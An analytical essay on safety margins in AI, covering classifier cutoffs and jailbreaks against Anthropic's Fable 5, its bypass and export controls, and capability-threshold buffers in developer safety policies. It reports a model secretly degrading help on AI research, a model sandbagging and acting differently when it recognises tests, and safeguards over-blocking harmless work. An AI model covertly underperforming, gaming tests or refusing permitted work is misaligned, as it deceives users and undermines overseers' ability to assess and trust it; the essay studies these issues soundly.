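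On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a larger safety margin in its classifiers than it had ever used. Three days later it withdrew the model because the US government had imposed export controls after researchers found a way past the classifiers. Anthropic replied that the researchers had reached only material within the margin, not the dangerous material the margin was meant to protect.

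### Choosing a cutoff

A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Lowering the cutoff reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The size of that increase depends on how the classifier scores ordinary requests, and the total number of false positives can be very large because nearly all requests are harmless.

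Suppose a classifier screens a million requests to a chatbot, 100 of them harmful. At a high cutoff, it catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, so it misses 10 harmful requests and blocks about 1,000 harmless ones. At a lower cutoff, it catches 99 percent and wrongly blocks 5 percent, so it misses one harmful request and blocks about 50,000 harmless ones. About 11 of every 12 blocked requests are harmless at the high cutoff, and about 499 of every 500 are harmless at the lower one.

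For each of the nine extra requests it catches, the lower cutoff produces about 5,400 more false positives. It is therefore worthwhile if a missed request does, on average, more than 5,400 times as much damage as a wrongly blocked one. That is doubtful if the worst outcome is an insult, and much more plausible if a miss could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer can also reduce the harm from false positives by having a weaker model answer the blocked requests. Users then lose only the difference in quality between the two models' answers, which makes a low cutoff easier to justify.

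These percentages apply to requests that nobody has reworded to fool the classifier. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If scores run from 0 to 1 and plainly worded harmful requests score at least 0.9, a jailbreak has to lower the score by at least 0.4 when the cutoff is 0.5, and by at least 0.7 when the cutoff is 0.2. The margin holds as long as d, the largest drop that attackers can achieve, is smaller than the drop they need. This gap is adversarial, so developers have to estimate d by attacking the classifier themselves.

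Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of getting through, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. At 1 percent, it takes 230 attempts. The lower cutoff gives the developer more time to notice the attempts and close the account.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Developers can also choose a cutoff by capping the share of harmless requests they are willing to block. They score a sample of ordinary traffic and choose the lowest cutoff that keeps the share of blocked requests within the cap. With a cap of 0.5 percent, for example, no more than 5 in 1,000 requests can score above the cutoff. Developers need to label little of the sample because nearly all of it is harmless.

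Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, had to be practical in this sense as well as robust. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the chatbot may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic generated artificial training examples from these rules. The main aim was to stop *universal* jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour instead of one answer.

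According to Anthropic, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent.

The 4.4 percent came from a prepared set of attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams earned a total of $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks. A classifier that stopped over 95 percent of the prepared attacks failed within days when people could search for new ones.

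Anthropic's 2026 successor refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, and 1,700 hours of red-teaming (attacks by testers working for the developer) produced no universal jailbreak. In its first stage, a check that takes little compute screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. If the first stage flags 5 percent of harmless requests and the second blocks 1 percent of those, the system blocks 0.05 percent of harmless requests. The first stage can have a wide margin because a false alarm there uses some computing time but doesn't block anyone. The margin is also necessary, because a harmful request that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

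### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead (Anthropic calls this a fallback), and the user received a notice.

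Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough for a model as capable as Fable 5, so it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. In cybersecurity it drew finer distinctions. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a four-category list of what the classifiers should and should not block.

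| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow in principle, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false positives in the margin |

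The classifier's cutoff is stricter than the limit it enforces, which lies between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request must look very clearly safe to get through, and that this margin was much larger than at any earlier launch.

Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure includes requests that Anthropic meant to block, and a session can contain many requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. The rate for a particular user could also be very different from the average, since a biologist might run into the classifiers in almost every session and a novelist might never notice them.

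Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see. According to its documentation, the model would recognise requests aimed at developing frontier language models and become less effective without telling the user. Two days after the launch, Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic had apologised after an outcry and promised to make this safeguard visible. However, LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes the company as saying that invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly", with very few false positives. Attackers can see which attempts a visible safeguard blocks, which helps them search for one that works, so the classifier needs a wider margin for the same protection.

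### The bypass and the export controls

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

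On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A hypothetical increase of half a percentage point in the false-positive rate would block 5,000 more of every million harmless requests.

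Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter, which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed before the US lifted its export controls. The filter may not have been the only reason the US lifted them, since Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome "a fragile truce".

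The 99 percent figure also applies to only one known technique, so it gives little information about new ones. When the model returned, The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted that questions remained about how to assess future jailbreaks.

### Whether the safeguard had failed

Anthropic's defence depends on a comparison with other models. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists as tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. So the bypass gave an attacker nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic concludes that the researchers had entered the margin, where it blocks requests that are unlikely to be dangerous, and that the margin had worked as intended.

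If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone from these vulnerabilities. An order aimed at foreign nationals was also an odd response to a faulty classifier, since an American attacker could have used the same bypass. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

The government nevertheless acted as if the safeguard had failed, and there are good arguments for doing so. The classifier should have blocked these requests and did not. On 12 June, three days after launch, it would have been hard to know whether the same technique could produce more dangerous answers. Anthropic's comparison settles how dangerous the reported answers were, but not what else the technique might have produced. The company was also judging its own product and had a strong commercial interest in the result.

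The exploit code is the most awkward part of Anthropic's case because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk, a category the classifiers should always block, rather than as part of the margin. Anthropic describes the work in the report as routine and defensive, and a demonstration that a flaw exists is much less useful to an attacker than an exploit ready for use. Still, Anthropic concedes in its explanation of the margin that a minor jailbreak can sometimes reach "ambiguously harmful behavior" beyond it.

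Any O-ring erosion contradicted the engineers' prediction. Anthropic, by contrast, said at launch that it was probably impossible to prevent all jailbreaks, so one minor bypass doesn't refute its analysis. But it had not predicted how many minor bypasses to expect, or how soon, so nobody could tell whether one within three days was normal.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for such disputes, in a draft it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. It combines four scores: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can obtain it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other scores.

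One of the examples is Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it before any other tool could would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would get level 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is a sensible way to measure the harm from one answer, but it is less suitable for measuring how well a classifier works, because testers may try a powerful technique on an easy target first. Reviewers can raise the final level at their discretion, for example if several jailbreaks are more dangerous in combination, but they first have to suspect that the technique can do more than the evidence shows.

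Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrow question of harm. But the government worried about how widely the technique would work, which the comparison with weaker models could not show. Testing the same technique on harder and more dangerous tasks could have addressed that worry.

### Fewer blocks in August and September

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model,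 by then Claude Opus 5.

A developer can achieve such a reduction by raising the cutoff or by training a better classifier. In the invented example, the low cutoff blocked 50,000 harmless requests and caught 99 of the 100 harmful ones. An 85 percent reduction would leave 7,500 harmless requests blocked. With a higher cutoff, the classifier might catch only 95 of the harmful requests, while a better classifier might still catch 99. Users would notice the same improvement in both cases, but raising the cutoff would let through five harmful requests instead of one.

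No one can tell the difference from the number of fallbacks. Harmful requests are so rare that if the classifier stopped catching them altogether, the total number of blocks in the example would fall by only a further 0.2 percent. To show the difference, the developer has to test the new classifier on known harmful requests and publish how many it misses.

Anthropic seems to have done some of both. Its diagram shows the boundary moving towards the harmful end, which means a smaller margin, and the company says the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Anthropic checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research but gave no miss rate.

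Anthropic changed the rules behind the cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, to let the model look for vulnerabilities in software. *Made with Fable 5.1* tells users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Part of that reduction came from the rule change, because allowing more requests leaves fewer to block. Interventions can therefore fall even if the classifier is no better at avoiding false positives, which are blocks on permitted requests.

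Finding vulnerabilities was also the main behaviour in Amazon's report. Less than three months after a bypass of that kind had led to export controls, Anthropic allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities with the model, which fits its claim that the behaviour had never been very dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model explains that the classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs whose source code is not available, because attackers rely on that technique more than defenders do. The classifiers also still block the development of working exploits.

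According to the same document, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because it was better at cyberattacks than earlier models. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired less often on harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but more often than Opus 5's. A wide margin is compatible with fewer false positives if the classifier improves or the rules change, and Anthropic reports both. It has not published how much of the 60 percent came from each.

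### What the margin cost users

Some complaints came from people whose work had nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Mike Loukides, who compiles a monthly list of technology trends for O'Reilly, had used Claude daily for a couple of months to summarise articles from about a dozen news sites. One day the summarising stopped working, and Loukides called the latest safeguards "overly fussy and limiting". Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) calls this a major criticism among developers.

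Anthropic's benchmark results reflect some of the performance lost to safeguards. In a test of everyday computer use, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where a safeguard intervened. Fable 5 also scored zero on such tasks in a test of business workflows. On the other benchmarks, an Opus model completed these tasks instead, which probably also lowered the scores.

Other critics thought the safeguards were too weak. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported mixed reactions that day and warnings from security experts that the guardrails might not be enough. Both complaints can be correct about the same classifier, because if its scores separate harmful from harmless requests poorly, a developer can block thousands of harmless requests and still miss dangerous ones.

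Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic was "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to block fewer harmless requests as testing continued. Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. In the meantime, people could use Fable 5 for everything else.

This is a good answer to most frustrated users. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, a biologist would have used Opus 4.8 for every question. With the margin, the biologist used Opus 4.8 only for biology and Fable 5 for the rest. The argument is weaker for someone whose long automated task stops halfway, or who paid for the more expensive model expecting to use it for research.

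It doesn't address the security experts' concern. They saw the alternative to an early release as a later one with better safeguards, and a harmful request that the classifier missed in the meantime could hurt people who had never used the model. Whether the release was worth that risk depends on how many harmful requests got through, which can't be determined from the number of harmless requests blocked.

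### How Anthropic tested the margin

Before the launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic disclosed this in the launch announcement and said it aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect them before anyone used them on a large scale.

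One thousand hours of testing without a universal jailbreak is limited evidence of safety. If testers find such jailbreaks at random at a constant rate, that result gives 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours. If 10,000 people then each spent an hour on attacks, up to about 30 successes would be consistent with that limit. The calculation also assumes that real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers.

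A security firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from it alone. Four sessions ended with a working exploit, but in each case another model supplied essential parts, and Anthropic expects weaker models to do about as much unaided. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker built by the firm Gray Swan got useful information on none of 100 harmful questions and two of 100 dual-use questions. By the sample-size formula for reactors, no successes on 100 questions rules out a success rate above about 3 percent, if the questions are typical of what attackers ask.

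The system card for Fable 5.1 also includes something close to a false-negative rate. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity classifiers on harmful examples and charted the share they flagged. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" this test, meaning they caught practically everything. But Anthropic assembled the examples itself, and a test that every new classifier passes can no longer show which one has the wider margin. In a separate test, an automated attacker could make 400 calls to the model and return to an earlier point after a block. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in this test.

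The August announcement gave the 85 percent reduction in fallbacks for biology but no miss rate, although a miss could do the most damage there. Anthropic has reason to withhold some details. It redacts parts of its public safety plans to avoid informing attackers about its current protections, and publishing the test questions might well help them. An overall miss rate, with a short description of how testers measured it, would reveal much less, and outsiders need it to judge whether the smaller margin was safe.

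In October, Anthropic published results that cast doubt on how much human testing can show. It had compared its own automated red-teaming system with participants in its bug bounties for the biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of classifiers, 24 pairs in all. According to Anthropic, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and equalled it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

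These are Anthropic's assessments of its own system, and it had not yet published a detailed account. They also concern biology, while the 1,000 hours before the launch were spent on cybersecurity. Even so, they show that months of human effort had missed stronger attacks. In the notation of the first section, the bounties had given a lower bound on d, and the automated search raised it. Anthropic can now find such weaknesses before a release and retrain the classifier on them. Attackers with capable models could build similar systems, so a margin Anthropic based on human attacks may be too small.

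None of these tests covers traffic that never reaches the classifier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an earlier failure of this kind. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the model. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Lowering the cutoff would not have blocked any of the contractors' requests.

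## Buffers below dangerous-capability thresholds

Safety classifiers cost money and block harmless requests, so developers reserve strict ones like Fable 5's for models capable enough to need them. They decide which models those are using a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which their policy calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

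A developer that waited for a test to show that a model had crossed this threshold would usually act too late. Developers run their full set of tests only every few months, and in between they keep training the model and giving it better tools. Stronger safeguards also take time to build. A test can also understate what a model can do, because the prompts were poor or the model did not use its full ability. Developers therefore use an *alert threshold*, a lower test score at which a model may soon reach the capability threshold. The distance between the two thresholds is the margin, which developers usually call a buffer. It has to cover the difference between the model as tested and the model people will be using months later.

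### Measuring the buffer in effective compute

The earliest policies measured this distance in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. In Anthropic's definition, a new model has four times the effective compute of an old one if it does as well on relevant tasks as the old one would have with four times the computing power. A developer can reach this by using four times as many chips, or by doubling the chips and finding a method that needs half as much computation.

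Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, set out a plan to test models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training after the main run). A sixfold rise corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. The company would design its tests so that a model triggered a warning before it came within a sixfold rise, or three months of fine-tuning, of a capability threshold (a "critical capability level").

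That buffer was only as large as the interval between tests, so it left no room for error. Suppose the critical level is 600 units of effective compute, the alert threshold is 100, and models are tested after each sixfold increase. A model that tests at 99 triggers no warning and reaches 594 by the next test, just under the critical level. But if the first test understated the model's ability by 10 percent, the model was actually at 110 and will reach 660 by the next test, which is above the critical level.

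Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, combined a test at every fourfold rise with a sixfold buffer between the alert threshold and the capability threshold. A model just below the alert threshold at one test would therefore still be a factor of 1.5 short of the capability threshold at the next.

The time a buffer allows depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, effective compute rises fourfold in about 7.6 months and sixfold in about 9.8 months. If progress were twice as fast, both times would halve.

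Effective compute largely misses improvements made after the main training run, such as those from fine-tuning, better prompts and new tools. Anthropic had no good measure of these improvements, so it used elapsed time as a proxy. This works only if they arrive at a steady pace, and they have not. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up in several measures of ability at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. These models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning after the main run, so the time-based part of the rule had more to cover when elapsed time had become a less reliable proxy.

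### How the two companies changed their rules

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time limit from three months to six. It had found that testing every three months forced its teams to run tests instead of improving them. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer it should require. It removed a rule to spend 1 percent of computing power on drawing out a model's full ability as well.

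Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a burden of proof replaced the numerical buffer. The company had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, and that it was unlikely to reach the threshold even with the improvements a moderately resourced group could make. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. In effect, the buffer grew with the company's uncertainty. That is a sensible way to set a margin when nobody can calculate the gap, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a factor of six.

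Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) dropped the sixfold and three-month figures too. The company planned to test its most powerful models "regularly" and to use an alert threshold to flag when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. If progress made the buffer too small, the company could test more often or move the alert threshold.

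Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) requires a full assessment before the company first releases a new frontier model outside Google. The company repeats the assessment for a later version only if the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. The glossary places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than critical levels but does not quantify the gap.

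Version 3.1 also added *tracked capability levels* for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. The company applies safeguards to these in proportion to the lower risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), stresses that a model at a tracked level is already a concern in its own right, whereas an alert threshold only warns that a model is approaching a critical level. The review welcomes the earlier safeguards but notes that the framework does not explain how significant harm from a biological weapon differs from severe harm.

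Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and removed the trigger based on effective compute. It now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

| Date | Policy | When to test or report | Buffer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Fourfold effective compute or three months | Sixfold effective compute |
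| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | Sixfold effective compute and three months of fine-tuning | The same as the interval |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Fourfold effective compute or six months | No number; Anthropic must show enough distance |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | "Regularly" | Alert threshold, no number |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Risk Report every three to six months | No number |
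| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Before a new frontier model's first outside release, then after material gains | Alert threshold "marginally earlier", no number |

Neither company states in its current text how large a buffer it keeps, although the EU's Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to have a safety margin.

### The arithmetic of a time buffer

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress with a *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026).

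If the time horizon doubles every T months, it grows in t months by a factor of

2^(t/T).

For a six-month interval, this factor is about 1.8 at the old pace and 3.2 at the new one. To keep it at 1.8 at the new pace, a developer would have to test about every three months, the interval Anthropic gave up in 2024.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can do 40-hour tasks, and tests its models every six months. At the old pace, the alert threshold should be 40/1.8, or about 22 hours. A model that scores 21 hours sets off no alert. If the doubling time is really 3.6 months, the model's successors pass 40 hours after a little over three months and reach about 67 hours by the next test. The developer would have needed to set the alert threshold at about 12.6 hours.

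The buffer also has to cover the time it takes to respond. In 2025 Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. If new safeguards then take another three months, the buffer must last ten months instead of six, and the alert threshold falls to 5.8 hours. It falls further if the tests understate ability. For a capability threshold L and tests that show only 1/e of a model's true time horizon, the alert threshold should be

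L / (e × 2^(t/T)).

With e = 2, that is about 2.9 hours. METR found that public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours, so every leading model would set off this alert. The alert would be correct by the formula, but the developer could no longer use it to tell which models are close to the threshold.

These figures come mostly from software tasks, and nobody has a comparable trend for the skills needed to make a weapon. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Laboratory work in biology is probably one of them, so a factor of 3.2 may be too pessimistic there. The pace could also change again. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

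A buffer is also useless if the tests stop below the threshold. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. A model that completes nearly all of them might have a time horizon of 20 hours or 200. METR has since added longer tasks, but these are slow and expensive to prepare because a skilled person has to do each one to find out how long it takes.

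### Drawing out a model's full ability

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Attackers may do it better than the testers did, since thousands of people can spend months looking for good prompts and tools after a release. Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put far more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing the risk.

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's testers had to use models with their training to refuse harmful requests removed, since an attacker might bypass that training. They also had to do basic fine-tuning to help the models follow instructions and use tools, and consider what an attacker could gain from expert prompts and further fine-tuning. Anthropic included headroom for improvements in the months after the test, but called these improvements "very difficult" to estimate.

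The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, describes an experiment on how much a model's results depend on the set-up. The models had to predict how well RNA sequences performed an unknown function and design better ones. The basic set-up gave them up to two hours of computing with their tools. The second gave them up to 24 hours, twice as much text to work with, and eight scored reports by an earlier model. Without retraining, Mythos 5 and two other models did better in the second set-up on every measure except the accuracy of predictions across all sequences. Because the time, the text allowance and the reports all changed together, the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

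Scores can also fall for reasons that have little to do with ability. In one long virology task, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Two earlier models had scored 0.81 and 0.82, but the more capable Mythos 5 scored 0.77 because its answers were shorter and skipped small steps that earned points. Anthropic concluded that the model had not become less capable, and other evidence supported this conclusion, including a score of 0.91 on a similar task. A developer that relied on the first task alone would have cleared Mythos 5 despite flagging the two weaker models.

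Errors of this size are a good reason for a buffer. If several teams test the same model with different prompts and tools, the spread of their results roughly shows how much a single team might miss. A developer can then base e on evidence, much as robot engineers measure the gap between simulation and hardware. The estimate is still likely to be too low, because every team is limited to the methods known at the time.

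### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects it is being tested could deliberately underperform, which is called *sandbagging*. It would have an incentive to do this if it could infer that a high score would lead to tighter controls.

Recent models often recognise tests. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a pharmacy system was about to dispense a blood thinner at ten times the normal dose. Mythos 5 described the situation in its reasoning as a "classic agentic safety test" and considered what the "correct" behaviour for the test was. Anthropic also searched the model's internal activity for signs of this awareness and found high rates across its simulated scenarios, including when the model had written nothing about being tested. The different measures of awareness agreed only weakly, so the exact rates are unreliable.

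Researchers suppressed three internal patterns associated with Mythos 5's awareness of being tested, to see whether that awareness changes its behaviour. Suppressing one made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more, for example by accepting claims of authorisation it could not verify. Suppressing the other two had smaller and less consistent effects. The experiment measured behaviour rather than ability, but it shows why a good result deserves less trust when the model recognises the test.

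Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. In a task about getting dangerous DNA past suppliers' screening, a version of Mythos 5 without training to refuse harmful requests noticed that the format looked like an automated test and gave this as part of its justification for helping.

To check for sandbagging, Anthropic had an earlier Claude model grade 2,440 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, and a researcher read the nine most suspicious. In two, the version of the model without refusal training wrote that it did not intend to try very hard to evade DNA screening. In six, it considered refusing but decided to make a real effort. In the last, a model declined to cheat on a speed test, which is of little concern.

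The result is mildly reassuring. Anthropic did not find the behaviour it feared in the final model, and the two doubtful answers may have been no worse than usual. But the grader saw only the transcripts, and Mythos 5 sometimes treats a prompt as a possible test without writing that down. The sample also included no tests that were critical to Anthropic's decisions about its thresholds.

No fixed buffer can cover a model that deliberately hides its ability. In the 40-hour example, an alert threshold of 2.9 hours allows for tests that show half of a model's true time horizon. If a model that can do 60-hour tasks deliberately scores 2 hours, the test shows only a thirtieth of its true horizon. Lowering the alert threshold to 1 hour would not help if the model could then deliberately score half an hour.

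Developers have to make sandbagging harder instead, for example by testing abilities that a model has less reason to hide. Several of the tests that mattered most for Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons involved harmless work, such as protecting rice from a plant disease. To assess AI research ability, Google DeepMind may also use evidence of how much its models speed up the company's own work. A model that did well in daily use and badly in tests would reveal that it was sandbagging, unless it held back in both. Effective compute also had an advantage here, because Anthropic planned to measure it during the main training run, when a model has probably had little chance to learn to act strategically in tests.

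### What happened when models entered the buffer

Google DeepMind's Gemini models have reached alert thresholds, but an alert does not automatically bring in new safeguards. Under version 3.1, the company first assesses how close the model is to the critical level and then draws up a response plan. The plan usually centres on safeguards, but it may include a new alert threshold if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. Changing the threshold is reasonable if the company has evidence, apart from its wish to release the model, that the buffer was larger than necessary. Without that evidence, the change resembles NASA's decision, after turbine blades cracked, to set their permitted running time at the point where the cracks had appeared.

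Anthropic's models entered the buffer in 2025. That May, the company introduced its "ASL-3" safeguards as a precaution, without having established that any model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards include classifiers to guard against misuse for biological and chemical weapons, and better protection against model theft.

Nine months later, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". The company had expected them to cross thresholds at a recognisable moment. Models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a large trial in a real laboratory, and those results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available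 by the time they end.

In June 2026, 13 months after introducing the safeguards, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a set of virology questions with images, while experts averaged 0.22, so the tests had long since stopped measuring how far models were from the threshold.

By then Anthropic was also unsure about a higher threshold, for *novel* chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the threshold but did not cross it, and called this judgement "much less clear" than those for earlier models.

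The strongest evidence of danger came from the exercise with rice. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists, were each paired with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

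With only six teams, two teams without specialists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five, even if all six had been equally good. The exercise is weak evidence that the generalists were better. The more worrying possibility is that they were no worse, which would mean that the model had made up for years of specialist training. The 72.5 days are the graders' estimate, not a measurement of teams working without the model.

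However, expert testers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas they considered new. The model also tended to carry out plans even after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. It expected the model to speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and increase their chances of success, but not to replace most kinds of world-class expertise. Anthropic released Fable 5 with the broader biology classifiers and kept its existing protection against theft.

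### Whether acting early shows that the buffer worked

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 is the best argument for buffers. The company could not tell whether its models were dangerous, so it assumed that they were, as its policy required, and put the safeguards in place. This was sound whether or not the models were dangerous, which is what a buffer is supposed to achieve. The safeguards arrived in time if they were needed, and otherwise they only used some computing power and wrongly blocked some requests. Anthropic says that the policy also led it to develop better classifiers and that the burden on the company was reasonable.

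The argument does not extend easily to the higher thresholds. Under the 2025 policy, the next threshold for weapons covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by "substantially accelerating existing processes". Anthropic expected to need much stronger safeguards at that point. It would also have had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, which is difficult when the model is close to it. By 2026 the threshold covered replacing scarce experts but no longer covered speeding up their work. Anthropic revised the wording again on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5, to "better track the threat model of concern".

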